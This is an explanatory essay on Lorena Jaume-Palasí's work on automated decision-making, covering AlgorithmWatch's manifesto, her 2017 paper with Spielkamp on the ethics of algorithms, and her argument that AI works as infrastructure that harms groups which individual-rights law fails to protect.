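# Lorena Jaume-Palasí on algorithmic governance and European AI regulation

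## Automated decisions and the founding of AlgorithmWatch, 2016

Lorena Jaume-Palasí is a legal philosopher who works on the ethics and regulation of automated decision-making (ADM), the use of data and software to make or prepare decisions about people. Banks use ADM to judge loan applications, police forces to decide where to patrol, and some American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 Jaume-Palasí co-founded AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates such systems and campaigns for rules on them. She later founded another non-profit, The Ethical Tech Society. Her central argument is that Western law and ethics mostly protect people as individuals, whereas ADM sorts them into groups and comes to work like infrastructure, so rules built around individual rights miss much of the harm. She developed this argument over several years, partly with co-authors,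 starting with a short manifesto that she and three colleagues published in May 2016.

### Career and organisations

Internet Policy Review's author profile, *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*, lists her as a lecturer and doctoral researcher in practical philosophy at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. She worked there on moral conflicts, and on privacy and anonymity as problems of legal philosophy. She was also active in internet governance, the loose set of forums where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners debate how the internet should run. She headed the secretariat of the German Internet Governance Forum, the national offshoot of a United Nations forum, according to RightsCon's conference biography, *Lorena Jaume-Palasi*. She founded the UN forum's Dynamic Coalition on Publicness, and also used "publicness" as a technical term in her 2017 work. She has also advised the Spanish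 government and European institutions on AI.

AlgorithmWatch grew out of a failed grant application. The journalist Matthias Spielkamp told the story in *Can an algorithm help us to make decisions?* (Odenthal, 2018). He had spent four years looking for money to run workshops on algorithmic accountability, the question of who answers for what an automated system does. He then applied to the Volkswagen Foundation with the data journalist Lorenz Matzat and the computer scientist Katharina Zweig for funding for a project on predictive policing, but the foundation turned them down. Matzat registered the name "Algorithmwatch" anyway. Jaume-Palasí was not part of the bid, but Zweig's launch slides, *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms*, list her as one of four founders and give her profession as "legal philosopher".

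AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced its launch on 4 May 2016, during the re:publica conference in Berlin. It had a manifesto and a mission statement but received its first funding only a year later. The founders' initiative became a non-profit company in 2017, and Jaume-Palasí served as its executive director. In June 2018 the Theodor Heuss Foundation gave AlgorithmWatch one of that year's three medals for "a differentiated consideration of algorithms", according to the citation in AlgorithmWatch (2018). The foundation awarded the medal to the organisation, although some of Jaume-Palasí's biographies list it as hers.

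A reasonable guess is that Jaume-Palasí left AlgorithmWatch in the second half of 2018, but neither its notices nor her biographies give a date or a reason. In June 2018 she was representing AlgorithmWatch on a European Commission expert group. AlgorithmWatch later added a note to its announcement of that appointment, saying that the organisation has not belonged to the group since October 2018. Revista IDEES's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí* dates The Ethical Tech Society only to "shortly after" AlgorithmWatch. The two organisations' stated aims don't explain her departure, because they are similar. re:publica's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí* describes The Ethical Tech Society as a non-profit that studies automation and digitisation for their social relevance, which is close to what AlgorithmWatch set out to do. She was still its executive director when Colomina (2024) interviewed her for the Barcelona think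 tank CIDOB in *En conversación con Lorena Jaume-Palasí*. Spielkamp still runs AlgorithmWatch.

### One loan application, step by step

The founders wanted to move the discussion away from "the algorithm". According to Spielkamp, Zweig argued that a computer scientist can do very little with an algorithm alone. AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto* therefore defines "algorithmic decision making" (ADM) as a whole process that begins before data collection and ends with an action.

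The process starts when people design the procedures for gathering data. The bank and the credit bureau it buys information from decide what to record about applicants, such as income, debts, missed payments, and perhaps how often they have moved. This is already a judgment about what matters. If nobody thought to record rent payments, ten years of paying on time won't help the applicant.

The applicant then fills in a form, and the bureau provides her credit history. Somebody has decided which data sources to trust, how far back to look, and how to handle a blank field or an old debt that may belong to someone else with the same name.

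Next, data scientists design the algorithm. They pick a statistical method and a set of past loans for it to learn from, and they decide whether a good outcome is a loan repaid in full or a loan that made the bank money. They also have to weigh the mistake of refusing someone who would have repaid against the mistake of lending to someone who will not. In systems that learn from data, the designers write only some of the rules and the software derives others from correlations in the past loans, but people still choose the loans and the goal.

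The software now compares her with earlier borrowers who share her recorded features and produces a score, say 96.8 out of 100. This step can run without anyone at the bank, though someone decided how often to update the system and whether anybody checks its results against what borrowers later do. The score describes her only through a profile, a set of statistical categories that she shares with many other people.

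A score of 96.8 means nothing until someone interprets it, using what the manifesto calls a "human-defined interpretation model". The bank has decided to read the score as an estimate of how likely she is to repay and to treat anything above 97 as safe, so it considers her a risk. Another bank could set the threshold at 95 and consider her a good customer.

Last, the system acts, following a decision-making model that people have also defined. Here the rule is to refuse applicants below the line. The bank could instead have chosen to offer a smaller loan, ask for a guarantor or pass the file to an employee.

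At a workshop in June 2016, transcribed in EuroDIG's *Signed, sealed* (2016), Spielkamp admitted that the phrase "human-defined" is strictly redundant, since only humans could have defined these models. The founders had debated dropping it but kept it to stress how much of the process people determine. In her slides, Zweig makes the same point, describing a "long chain of responsibility" from the researchers who invent a method to the companies and institutions that act on its results.

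The definition is weak in its final step, where the system is supposed to "act automatically", because many of the cases that worried the founders do not end that way. The American risk scores that Spielkamp described at the workshop go to a judge, who decides. He also asked the audience whether an official with 200 cases a day, two minutes for each, and a computer's recommendation on every one is really deciding anything. AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement* is broader and covers processes that "predict or prescribe human action" as well as those that decide automatically. This wider definition is more useful and fits the mortgage example better, because many banks would have an employee look at the score before sending the letter. The mission statement also limits the organisation's interest to systems with social relevance. Without some such limit, the term would cover nearly everything,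 including a machine that sorts peas by size, which Spielkamp called an ADM system in a 2018 interview with Aaron Sterniczky.

### The manifesto's five principles

The four founders published the manifesto jointly, without identifying who wrote which parts. Spielkamp explained it point by point at the 2016 workshop. Jaume-Palasí attended as rapporteur, but she may not have shared all the reasons he gave.

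The first principle is that ADM is never neutral, because each of the steps above involves a choice that someone could have made differently. Spielkamp illustrated this with the recent row over Facebook's trending topics. When people learned that human editors had helped compile the list, they complained that it was no longer objective, which assumed that it had been objective when software alone compiled it. Several people in the audience objected that human beings are not neutral either, and that nobody can look inside a brain. Spielkamp largely agreed, and said a well-monitored system might be less prejudiced than a racist police officer. But he thought that societies had spent a long time working out how to hold people to account and had barely started doing so for automated decisions.

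Under the manifesto's second point, the creator of ADM is responsible for its results, and the designer is not the only creator. The German text on Zweig's slides has "creators" in the plural, which is clearer. In the mortgage example, this means that the bank cannot blame its software supplier for a threshold the bank set. Spielkamp extended the idea to users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours because users had taught it to post racist and sexist remarks, and Spielkamp suggested that those users bore some responsibility too. The obvious worry is that if so many people share responsibility, no one ends up responsible. The manifesto contains no rule for dividing it, and the 2017 paper was an attempt to supply one.

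According to the third, ADM has to be intelligible, because otherwise democratic control is impossible. The founders deliberately chose "intelligible" over "transparent". A company can be transparent by handing over five million datasets in which no one will find anything. As Spielkamp described it, intelligibility requires the company to explain which data it uses and how, and then to answer for the outcome based on that explanation. It could do this without opening its databases or publishing its code. The applicant would learn what counted against her, and the bank could not later excuse itself by saying it had described its system wrongly.

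The fourth principle gives democratic societies, rather than the applicant, the duty to bring this about through a mix of technology, regulation and oversight institutions. AlgorithmWatch's own experience suggests why. In 2018 it joined the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany to try to work out from the outside how SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates its scores. More than 27,000 people requested their records through the campaign and about 2,900 passed them on. But the volunteers were mostly well-off people with good scores, Spielkamp told Odenthal, which made it hard to show that the system was making systematic errors. An authority with legal powers could demand a proper sample. Spielkamp preferred to leave trading software to the financial regulator and diagnostic software to the bodies that already approve medical devices, rather than create one new agency for all algorithms.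 A panellist at the 2016 workshop had warned that innovation would stop if every algorithm needed an authority's approval, and relying on specialised regulators partly addresses that concern.

The fifth principle is that "we" have to decide how much of our freedom ADM may pre-empt. In the German version, we decide how much freedom we want to transfer to it, which sounds more like a delegation that voters could take back. Neither version rules out such a transfer. Spielkamp's example was a self-learning system that grants or refuses visas for reasons no one can explain. He said a society might well decide not to use it, but should make that decision through a democratic process.

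The founders did not oppose the technology. The manifesto's opening lines put "enormous dangers" next to "enormous promise", and the founders meant both. Spielkamp's (2016) slides for a United Nations meeting that December, *Holding algorithms accountable to protect fundamental rights*, listed discrimination as a risk and "less discrimination" as an opportunity. Whether a bank's customers face more or less discrimination depends on the choices described above and on whether anyone outside the bank can examine those choices.

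### What data protection law covers

Much of the mortgage applicant's existing legal protection comes from data protection law. In Europe this law applies when someone processes personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Her salary, her missed payments and the score the bank attaches to her name all qualify. The bank therefore has duties, and she has the right to ask for a copy of the data, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, object to the processing or have the data deleted. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since May 2018. It gives people no rights when nobody processes personal data.

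Achim Klabunde, an official at the European Data Protection Supervisor, told the 2016 workshop that the name "data protection" had caused endless misunderstanding, because the law protects people, not data. The law's inventors in the 1970s feared that computers would shift power to the state and large companies, through surveillance and automatic decisions. For that reason the 1995 directive included a rule on decisions based solely on automated processing, and the GDPR kept one. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

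The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Spielkamp complained to Sterniczky in 2018 that it fails as soon as a human takes part. In his example, which is the source of the numbers used above, the cutoff is 97 and the computer returns 96.8. The employee will most likely refuse the mortgage, since granting it would need a special justification. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

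That ruling helps people who have been given a score. But Klabunde had already pointed out in 2016 that decisions increasingly rest on data that does not relate to the people they affect and may not count as personal data at all. For example, the predictive policing systems then running in Germany used crime statistics, with no data on individuals, to forecast where offences would happen, according to Spielkamp. If such a forecast marks a district as dangerous, patrols increase, and the district's reputation and all its residents suffer. A resident who asked the police for her data would learn that the system held none.

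## The 2017 paper on the ethics of algorithms

In 2017, a year after the manifesto, AlgorithmWatch published *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* by Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp, two of its four founders. They tried to explain why the law had so little to offer that resident, and argued that the debate about ADM focused on individual rights while the systems act mainly on collectives. The paper does not separate their contributions, so none of its views can be attributed to Jaume-Palasí alone.

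Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp also thought that ethics should start with what people do, and that most researchers were wrong to start with the technology. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had catalogued how bias gets into computer systems. Designers introduce it, knowingly or not, and it can also arise from contact with users or from attempts to turn social matters into code. Friedman and Nissenbaum concluded that ethical analysis should start with the technology. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp accepted that bias is inevitable but disagreed with that conclusion.

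### Three technical remedies

One popular proposal was to have software supervise software. Because developers cannot always explain what a machine-learning system has done, several researchers wanted another algorithm to act as an ethical authority over it. At the bank, such a program would review the scores and block refusals that it classed as unfair. The authors object that its designers would have biases like anyone else's, and that the proposal assumes a program can weigh moral considerations at all. These objections work against a program meant to make ethical judgments. The paper contains no argument against a simpler supervisor that only counts refusals and alerts a human when one group's rate jumps, which requires no moral reasoning.

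Other researchers wanted technical criteria, many borrowed from data protection. Purpose limitation means using data only for a stated purpose, and data minimisation means collecting no more than that purpose requires. Transparency means publishing the code or explaining how it processes the data. The authors reply that the same algorithm can pick films and help with cancer research, so its risks depend on where people use it. They add that limits on data rule out some searches for patterns from the start.

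They also think these criteria rest on a mistake about privacy. Privacy matters because it lets people think and act independently of political and economic pressure, and control over one's data is only one way to do that. A mortgage applicant who must sign a consent form to be considered formally controls her data but gains very little independence. This point is good, but their further complaint that such criteria address the program and not the people is weaker, because purpose limitation in European law binds the bank, which can act.

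The last remedy is to restrict how certain information is used. A rule might forbid lenders to combine health data with financial data, or landlords to consider ethnic origin. The authors answer that an algorithm produces only patterns, which are statements of probability, and that discrimination happens when someone interprets a pattern and acts on it. The same pattern could also expose an unnoticed injustice, and a ban on the data would prevent that too.

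### What hidden information conceals

They use pregnancy as an example, which they admit is "somewhat pointed". Suppose a government wants to protect pregnant women from discrimination and declares pregnancy a purely private matter. After a certain month nobody can conceal a pregnancy, so the women would have to stay out of public view. They would no longer be a normal sight at work, debate about how workplaces should include them would end, and nobody could monitor how employers treated them.

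No actual privacy rule goes that far. A law can stop an employer from asking about pregnancy at an interview without hiding anyone. In a more ordinary version of the example, a company keeps no record of which employees have been pregnant, so nobody can check whether it promotes them less often. The paper doesn't distinguish between using a fact to make a decision and using it to check decisions afterwards, although an auditor could hold data that the hiring manager never sees.

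Jaume-Palasí made a stronger case in *Technikneutrale Ethik* ("technology-neutral ethics"), slides she presented alone the same year. She used a table of offending rates, apparently with invented numbers, to illustrate Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

| District | Germans | German offenders | Foreigners | Foreign offenders |
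|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 15 (3.00%) | 700 | 10 (1.43%) |
| B | 1,000 | 10 (1.00%) | 150 | 1 (0.67%) |
| C | 1,500 | 4 (0.27%) | 100 | 0 (0.00%) |
| D | 7,000 | 1 (0.01%) | 50 | 0 (0.00%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 30 (0.30%) | 1,000 | 11 (1.10%) |

Foreigners offend less often than Germans in every district, but in the total they seem to offend nearly four times as often. This is because 70% of the foreigners live in district A, where both groups offend most, while 70% of the Germans live in district D, where almost nobody offends. An analyst who had to leave out addresses would see only the total and draw the wrong conclusion.

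Leaving out nationality doesn't solve the problem either. The rate for all residents of district A is 25 in 1,200, or 2.08%. A system that used only the district would assign that figure to a foreigner there, although the rate for foreigners in A is 1.43%. So a ban meant to protect foreigners would make most of them look more dangerous. This doesn't mean the police should use nationality, but nobody would discover either error without both columns.

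### Can a machine have reasons?

The authors say all three remedies leave out human action, which they consider the proper subject of ethics. They argue that this objection is about more than terminology, because machines lack what responsibility requires.

According to the paper, behaviour counts as action when intentions control it, and a person controls her intentions when she bases them on reasons. To judge how responsible she is, others consider whether her convictions, reasons and actions fit together and how free she was, which depends on her age, health, emotional state and available alternatives. Responsibility therefore comes in degrees. The paper argues that an algorithm has no reasons, because it runs by cause and effect, whereas reasoning depends on whether the arguments are good. It also argues that an algorithm has no freedom. Either claim, if true, would be enough to rule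 out responsibility, so each needs to be tested separately.

The paper's claim about reasons relies on a result about first-order logic that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936. First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations. A formula in this language is valid if it is true whatever its terms stand for. "Everything is red or not red" is valid because it stays true when any other property replaces "red". In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert and his colleagues hoped to find a mechanical method for determining whether any given formula was valid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, Church and Turing showed that no such method exists.

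The paper concludes that machines cannot perform complex logical operations, but Church and Turing's theorem is much narrower. It rules out a method that always stops with the right answer about whether a formula is valid, but it does not rule out a search for proofs. Kurt Gödel had already shown that every valid formula has a proof, as the encyclopedia's supplement, *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, recounts. A program can therefore work through all possible proofs in order, and it will eventually reach one if the formula is valid. For some formulas that are not valid, the search runs forever, so the program never reports that no proof exists.

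The paper's example does not support its argument. The authors correctly write that a Turing machine can prove neither "Socrates is a person" nor "Socrates is not a person", but no human logician can prove either one by logic alone, because the answer depends on facts about Socrates. The sentence belongs to a simple part of the logic, with one-place properties and no relations, for which Leopold Löwenheim had found a decision method by 1915. A machine can therefore correctly determine that the sentence is not a logical truth.

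The argument also assumes that people can do what, according to the theorem, machines cannot, and the authors never defend this premise. Turing (1950) considered this objection to thinking machines and replied that its supporters had asserted, without proof, that "no such limitations apply to the human intellect". He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to be very pleased when a machine does.

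Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp took the step from the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, whom they quote. He puts it more strongly in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, writing that first-order logic does not "allow for algorithmic proof writing" and tracing this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. First-order logic does have an algorithm that writes proofs, even though Church and Turing showed that it has no decision method. Gödel's theorem turned out to imply their result.

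Machines are no longer bad at hard logic in practice, as someone could still have said they were in 2017. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. If the value varies appreciably, flipping some single variable must change it appreciably on average, however many variables there are. The required change may shrink as the polynomial's degree grows, but by no more than a fixed power of the degree. It follows that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

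According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts then went through the argument and understood it. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of another famous conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* at the time that no human seemed to have understood that proof yet. These results make the premise that machines are incapable of complex logic out of date. They do not contradict Church and Turing, because neither system can decide every formula.

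A defender of the 2017 paper could argue instead that writing out a proof is not the same as having reasons, though the paper doesn't include this argument about understanding. Nida-Rümelin also makes it, using John Searle's example of a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of it. If Searle is right, a machine could prove any number of theorems and still understand nothing.

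### Freedom

The claim about freedom does not depend on logic, so the failure of the step from Church and Turing does not affect it. The authors say that only beings that are free to act determine themselves, and that the actions of such beings originate in them, regardless of third parties or external conditions. A credit-scoring program does not determine itself in this way. The bank chose the program's goal and data, and the program cannot decide not to score people.

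The paper holds machines to a stricter standard than people, though. A few paragraphs earlier, it says that human free will is never absolute, that society forms it, and that a person acting autonomously still depends on her surroundings. If freedom comes in degrees for people, the paper should explain why machines have to meet an absolute standard.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test that avoids the double standard. He asks whether a system's behaviour is best explained by treating it as an agent that has intentions, can choose between alternatives and can control what it then does. If so, it has free will in a practical sense, even if its algorithms are deterministic. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied similar conditions to two AI agents built on large language models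 and found that they met them. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, replies that this functional autonomy differs from the autonomy that requires consciousness. It also raises the worry that talk of free machines will help people evade responsibility.

The systems that Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp discussed, such as credit scores and the ranking of posts on Facebook, would probably fail List's test too. We can explain a credit score without attributing intentions to it. Whether the agents of 2026 would pass is an open question, but the paper's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. A company stays responsible for work it assigns to an employee, even though the employee is certainly free, and a bank that assigned lending to a free machine would be responsible in much the same way.

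### Dividing the responsibility

The paper divides responsibility, which the manifesto had left undivided, among everyone who shapes the process. Clients commission a system and set its purpose, developers choose the method, and data scientists select the training data and often keep adjusting the system afterwards. Governments, companies and other organisations interpret the results and act on them. Users can share responsibility too, because a personalised Facebook timeline, for example, adapts to what its reader does.

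Each person's share of responsibility depends on what they could know, what options they had and how much they could control. This criterion gives some results, though it is not a formula. The reader of the timeline bears very little responsibility, since she influences the ranking without knowing how. The data scientist knows much more, and the company that chose to rank posts by engagement could have chosen otherwise. The mortgage applicant bears no responsibility for the bank's threshold, because she can neither see it nor change it.

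If nobody could foresee what a complex system would do, every share of responsibility might be small even though the harm is large. The authors note that the usual response to such systems is to restrict them in advance, often with an outright ban. They prefer to apply a rule from decision theory for choices under uncertainty and minimise the greatest possible harm. A bank unsure how a self-adjusting system will behave might restrict it to small loans, where even the worst outcome is bearable.

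They also argue that anyone who can influence a step has a duty to intervene, even if they are not in charge of the whole process. They compare this to the duty to help at the scene of an accident. The duty to intervene would cover an engineer who notices that a data source is wrong, even if fixing it is a colleague's job. But an accident is easier to notice than a skewed score, which looks like any other number, so the duty will mean little unless organisations also give people the means to detect such errors.

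### Publicness and individual goods

Deciding which duties apply to a system also requires knowing what kind of system it is. Regulators usually ask whether it processes personal data and then which sector it belongs to, such as health or finance. The authors would start with its role in society. They separate individual goods, which serve or concern particular people, from publicness, which concerns people collectively. Publicness divides into the societal frame, meaning the places and services through which people meet and reach shared goods, and the collective goods.

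The paper says little about responsibility for individual goods, so the last column of the table is partly inferred from the legal rules the paper mentions.

| Category | Example | Who controls it | Who has access | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal frame | A search engine | A small group, here the company that runs it | The frame itself shapes who gets access, and to what | That group |
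| Collective good | An openly shared body of knowledge | The collective | Everyone, or so the norm requires | Many contributors, whose shares are hard to separate; users have a duty to help sustain it |
| Individual good, self-selected | A fitness tracker | The provider, and to some extent the user | People who choose it and could usually do without it | The provider, within the limits of the user's consent |
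| Individual good, used by third parties | A credit score | The lender and the credit bureau | The lender; the person scored may not know the score exists | The lender and the credit bureau |

The search engine matters most to the argument. Like town squares and transport networks, it is a societal frame. When public authorities provide such frames, strict rules and duties of accountability apply. Press and broadcasters, which shape public life without being part of the state, have special privileges and obligations. The authors observe that Google and Facebook now have a comparable role with neither, and ask whether private providers of a frame should also have special duties. One search engine can replace another, which is not true of lost knowledge, but a single company tends to dominate its format at any given time. A person who refuses any involvement with publicness gives up full participation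 in society.

A collective good must be open to access, the collective must be able to shape it, and those who use it owe something in return. An encyclopedia that volunteers write and anyone may edit fits these conditions well. A research archive behind a paywall is harder to classify. The paper presents the conditions as norms, so the archive's contents are probably a collective good that someone has wrongly closed off.

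The boundaries are less clear in real services. A small group runs the encyclopedia's servers and sets its editing rules, which makes the website a frame around a collective good. A fitness tracker is a personal choice, but if its owner's insurer asks for the data, it becomes a service that a third party uses to judge her. A music app is an individual good for listeners, but it is closer to the village square for musicians who can't reach an audience without it.

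The authors anticipate one such objection. Personalisation works by sorting people into profiles, so one could say nearly every personal service belongs under publicness. They answer with a theory of "we-rationality", according to which people reason differently as members of a group than when they pursue their own interests. On this view, publicness and individual goods call for different kinds of ethical reasoning. That may be true of people, but it doesn't settle how to classify software, which can serve one customer's interests while sorting a whole population.

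Credit scoring is hard to place in the paper's taxonomy, which puts it under individual goods because each score concerns one applicant. But the paper also argues that individuals face discrimination because of the group to which others assign them. Its example is a Mr M., whom neo-Nazis harass for his skin colour and because they take him for a refugee. A profile also assigns a mortgage applicant to a group. And if one bureau scores nearly every adult in a country, it largely determines who can rent a flat or borrow money, which is what a societal frame does according to the paper. The categories work better as questions to ask about each use of a system than as labels for whole systems, and the paper presents them as a structure for developing principles. It leaves open which duties a search engine or a credit bureau should have.

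## AI as infrastructure and harm to groups, 2018 to 2020

Credit bureaus fit badly into the 2017 taxonomy. Jaume-Palasí, by then writing alone, compared systems like them to roads and power grids. She argued that such systems mostly harm groups, so people who look for injured individuals will often find nothing wrong. She made this argument in *Why we are failing to understand the societal impact of artificial intelligence* (2019), an article for the journal *Social Research*, and in *Societies in the automation era* (2020), a freely available essay in Revista IDEES. The essay went online on 19 February 2020, but she probably wrote much of it a year earlier, since its notes give 4 January 2019 as the date she visited one web page. The two texts overlap closely, and a passage of the article that Antonio Vetro' quoted on a mailing list reappears in the essay almost word for word.

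### From profiles to infrastructure

Jaume-Palasí begins with personalisation, which she thinks people misunderstand. Software that chooses advertisements for a customer gives her a profile that combines categories such as people under 40, people who recently bought running shoes and people who live near a park. The profile is detailed enough that she may think the company knows her as an individual, but according to Jaume-Palasí many other people share it. They form an unnamed group whose members may not know it exists.

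Jaume-Palasí overstates how many people must share a profile. Thirty-three independent yes-or-no categories produce about 8.6 billion combinations, more than there are people on Earth, so a very detailed profile may fit only one person. Her main point still holds, because the company predicts what the customer will do from the behaviour of other people who share some of the same categories.

When an organisation automates a process, everyone involved starts dealing with one another through a layer of software. Social media companies, for example, determine the format in which users post and the time frame in which they interact, and these rules operate alongside the law on free speech. Jaume-Palasí calls such a layer "immaterial infrastructure". She distinguishes it from hard infrastructure, such as roads and cables, and from soft infrastructure, meaning the institutions that keep a country's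 schools, hospitals and economy running. She thinks it needs its own category because software does not simply carry out an institution's rules. Programmers have to translate an idea like fairness into mathematics, and the translation is never complete.

The effects of infrastructure are hard to see from any one place in it. If a city shortens the green phase of its pedestrian lights, cars move faster and older people struggle to cross. Each of them knows only that she couldn't cross one road in time. Someone who compares the timings with walking speeds across the whole city can see that the lights exclude a group. A tunnel too low for buses also excludes a group, because only people with cars can get through, even though nobody turns bus passengers away. Jaume-Palasí concludes that anyone who assesses AI by looking for damage to individuals will miss harm to groups, as would someone who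 studied a single crossing.

### How well AI fits the description

Jaume-Palasí writes that AI "is not a product; it is immaterial infrastructure", a stronger claim than her evidence supports. She names four traits of infrastructure and says AI has many of them.

The first is stability. Roads stay where they are and administrative procedures change slowly, whereas the code of an AI system changes constantly. She concedes this but replies that the layer remains even when the formulas in it change. That is true of credit scoring, since a bureau can revise its formula every year and lenders will still ask for the score. It is less true of predictive policing. Some British and American forces have abandoned it, according to *Infrastructure shortcuts*, a study of the data work behind such systems. German forces, however, have greatly increased their use of it in recent years, Vieth-Ditlmann reports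 in *Automating Injustice*. A system that a police force can drop when the contract ends is closer to a product than to infrastructure. Constant change also makes oversight harder, because an AI system, unlike a bridge, may have changed within a year of being approved. *The Right to AI* (2025), which argues for treating AI as societal infrastructure, lists this changeability and AI's opacity as the ways it differs from a city's infrastructure.

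Infrastructure is also modular. Jaume-Palasí bases her warning about modularity on Hannah Arendt's account of Nazi bureaucracy, in which officials who each handled one administrative step of mass murder could keep a moral distance from the result. Automation divides work too, and at a bank the person who cleans the data never meets a refused applicant. But manufacturers also build cars from modules, so modularity is weak evidence that something is infrastructure.

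The same is true of interdependence. Telephone networks need electricity, and AI needs both, but a toaster also needs electricity. It matters more whether other people depend on the system. Landlords and lenders depend on a credit bureau in a way that nobody depends on film recommendations.

Finally, a single household cannot provide infrastructure on its own. Jaume-Palasí quotes the economist Walter Buhr, who says that bread is not an infrastructure good because anyone can bake it. AI can still meet this test even though some models now run on a home computer, as her own example of electricity suggests. A household can buy a generator or solar panels, but it still needs the grid for a constant supply. Similarly, someone who runs a credit-scoring model at home still lacks the records of millions of borrowers and a bank that will accept her scores.

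Particular AI systems, rather than AI as such, therefore become infrastructure when many people have no practical way to avoid them. Her argument about harm needs only this narrower claim. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) locates the infrastructure in classifications and standards, and urges researchers to ask who is classifying people and for what purpose. Locating it there helps address the problem of stability, because a category such as "bad risk" can outlast any program that uses it.

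### Two cases without personal data

In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that a world map of runs and rides published by the fitness app Strava revealed military bases. Strava had anonymised the data, so the map identified no one. But in places such as Helmand province in Afghanistan, almost all the users seemed to be foreign soldiers, and their exercise routes showed up as bright outlines of their bases. Soldiers who had never installed the app were as exposed as those who had, and no privacy settings of their own could have protected them.

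The Strava case shows that anonymising individuals may not protect a group. It is weaker evidence about discrimination, because the company applied the same method to everybody. Unlike most groups, the soldiers also belonged to an organisation that could order them all to switch the app off.

Jaume-Palasí's other case, German predictive policing, is closer to her argument. Police in several states used software to forecast burglaries from the type of crime, method, place and time. Professional gangs tend to repeat a method in the same area, so a recent burglary can help predict the next one. The data protection authorities allowed the software because it processed no personal data and so fell outside their jurisdiction. Jaume-Palasí accepts that the software may help where there are few officers. But she asks two questions that the authorities' approval did not settle: whether the records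 over-represent some districts, and whether heavier patrols would reassure the residents of poor areas or drive out those who could afford to leave.

### A hypothetical city

Suppose a city has two districts, Northside and Southside, with equal patrols and 100 burglaries each in the first year. Northside residents report 80 of theirs, partly because their insurers require it. Southside residents report 50, because fewer of them have insurance or trust the police. The police then buy software that assigns patrols in proportion to reports. Suppose patrols deter some burglars, and the change moves ten burglaries a year from Northside to Southside.

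| | Northside | Southside | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries, year 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reports, year 1 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Share of patrols, year 2 | 62% | 38% | 100% |
| Burglaries, year 2 | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Reports, year 2 | 72 | 55 | 127 |

Southside now has more burglaries than Northside and far fewer patrols. The city has as many burglaries as before, but reports have fallen from 130 to 127 because some burglars have moved to a district where fewer victims call the police. Based on that drop, the police chief could sincerely call the software a modest success.

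A Southside victim who wanted to sue would have little legal basis for a claim. The system holds no data about her, so data protection law does not help. She would also have to show that better patrols would have prevented her burglary. The new patrol pattern caused ten of the district's 110 burglaries, but no one can tell which ten. Each victim therefore has about a 9% chance of being one of them, far below what a court would normally require. All 110 could lose, including the ten who were burgled because of the software.

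Not everyone in Northside would feel lucky. Police attention can also mean questioning, identity checks and searches, as Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* describes in research on Germany and three other countries. More patrols can therefore make a district safer but leave some residents worse off, such as a young man whom officers stop twice a month.

Jaume-Palasí also worries that such software may amplify existing bias. With burglary, the error partly corrects itself. In the third year Northside's share of patrols would fall to 72 out of 127, or 57%, which is still too high for a district with 45% of the burglaries. The danger is greater with offences that the police discover themselves, such as drug possession, because more patrols produce more records, which lead the software to send more patrols.

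None of this requires AI, since a police chief who stuck a pin in a map for every report would send the patrols to the same place. Software makes the error routine, and a supplier spreads it by selling the same program to many forces. A survey asking residents about burglaries they had not reported would reveal the error, but someone needs a reason to pay for it.

### Methodological individualism

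Jaume-Palasí blames the legal gap on methodological individualism, her term for the Western habit of analysing harm and protection person by person. (Social scientists use the term differently, to mean explaining social events through the actions of individuals.) In her account, older political theory began with people's duties to society, and modern constitutions reversed this by making the protection of individual rights the test of legitimate power. She thinks this obscured the purpose of rights. In Thomas Hobbes's theory, the state exists to end a war of all against all, and limited rights help people live together.

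She illustrates the point by comparing vervet monkeys, which eat in order of rank, with a pet dog, which eats alone and shares with no one. Someone who counted only individual benefits might call the dog freer, although its owner controls nearly everything else about its life.

Jaume-Palasí describes this individualism as inherent in Western law, but *The individual in the big data era* (2016) by Bart van der Sloot, whom she cites on group harm, suggests otherwise. The European Convention on Human Rights originally served mainly to restrain governments, and groups and other states could complain of abuses without being direct victims. The European Court of Human Rights later restricted privacy complaints, in general, to people who had themselves suffered significant harm. It still makes an exception for mass surveillance, where organisations can challenge a law without showing that it harmed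 anyone. If judges made the law more individualistic, judges and legislators can also reverse that change, which makes her programme more achievable than her own account implies.

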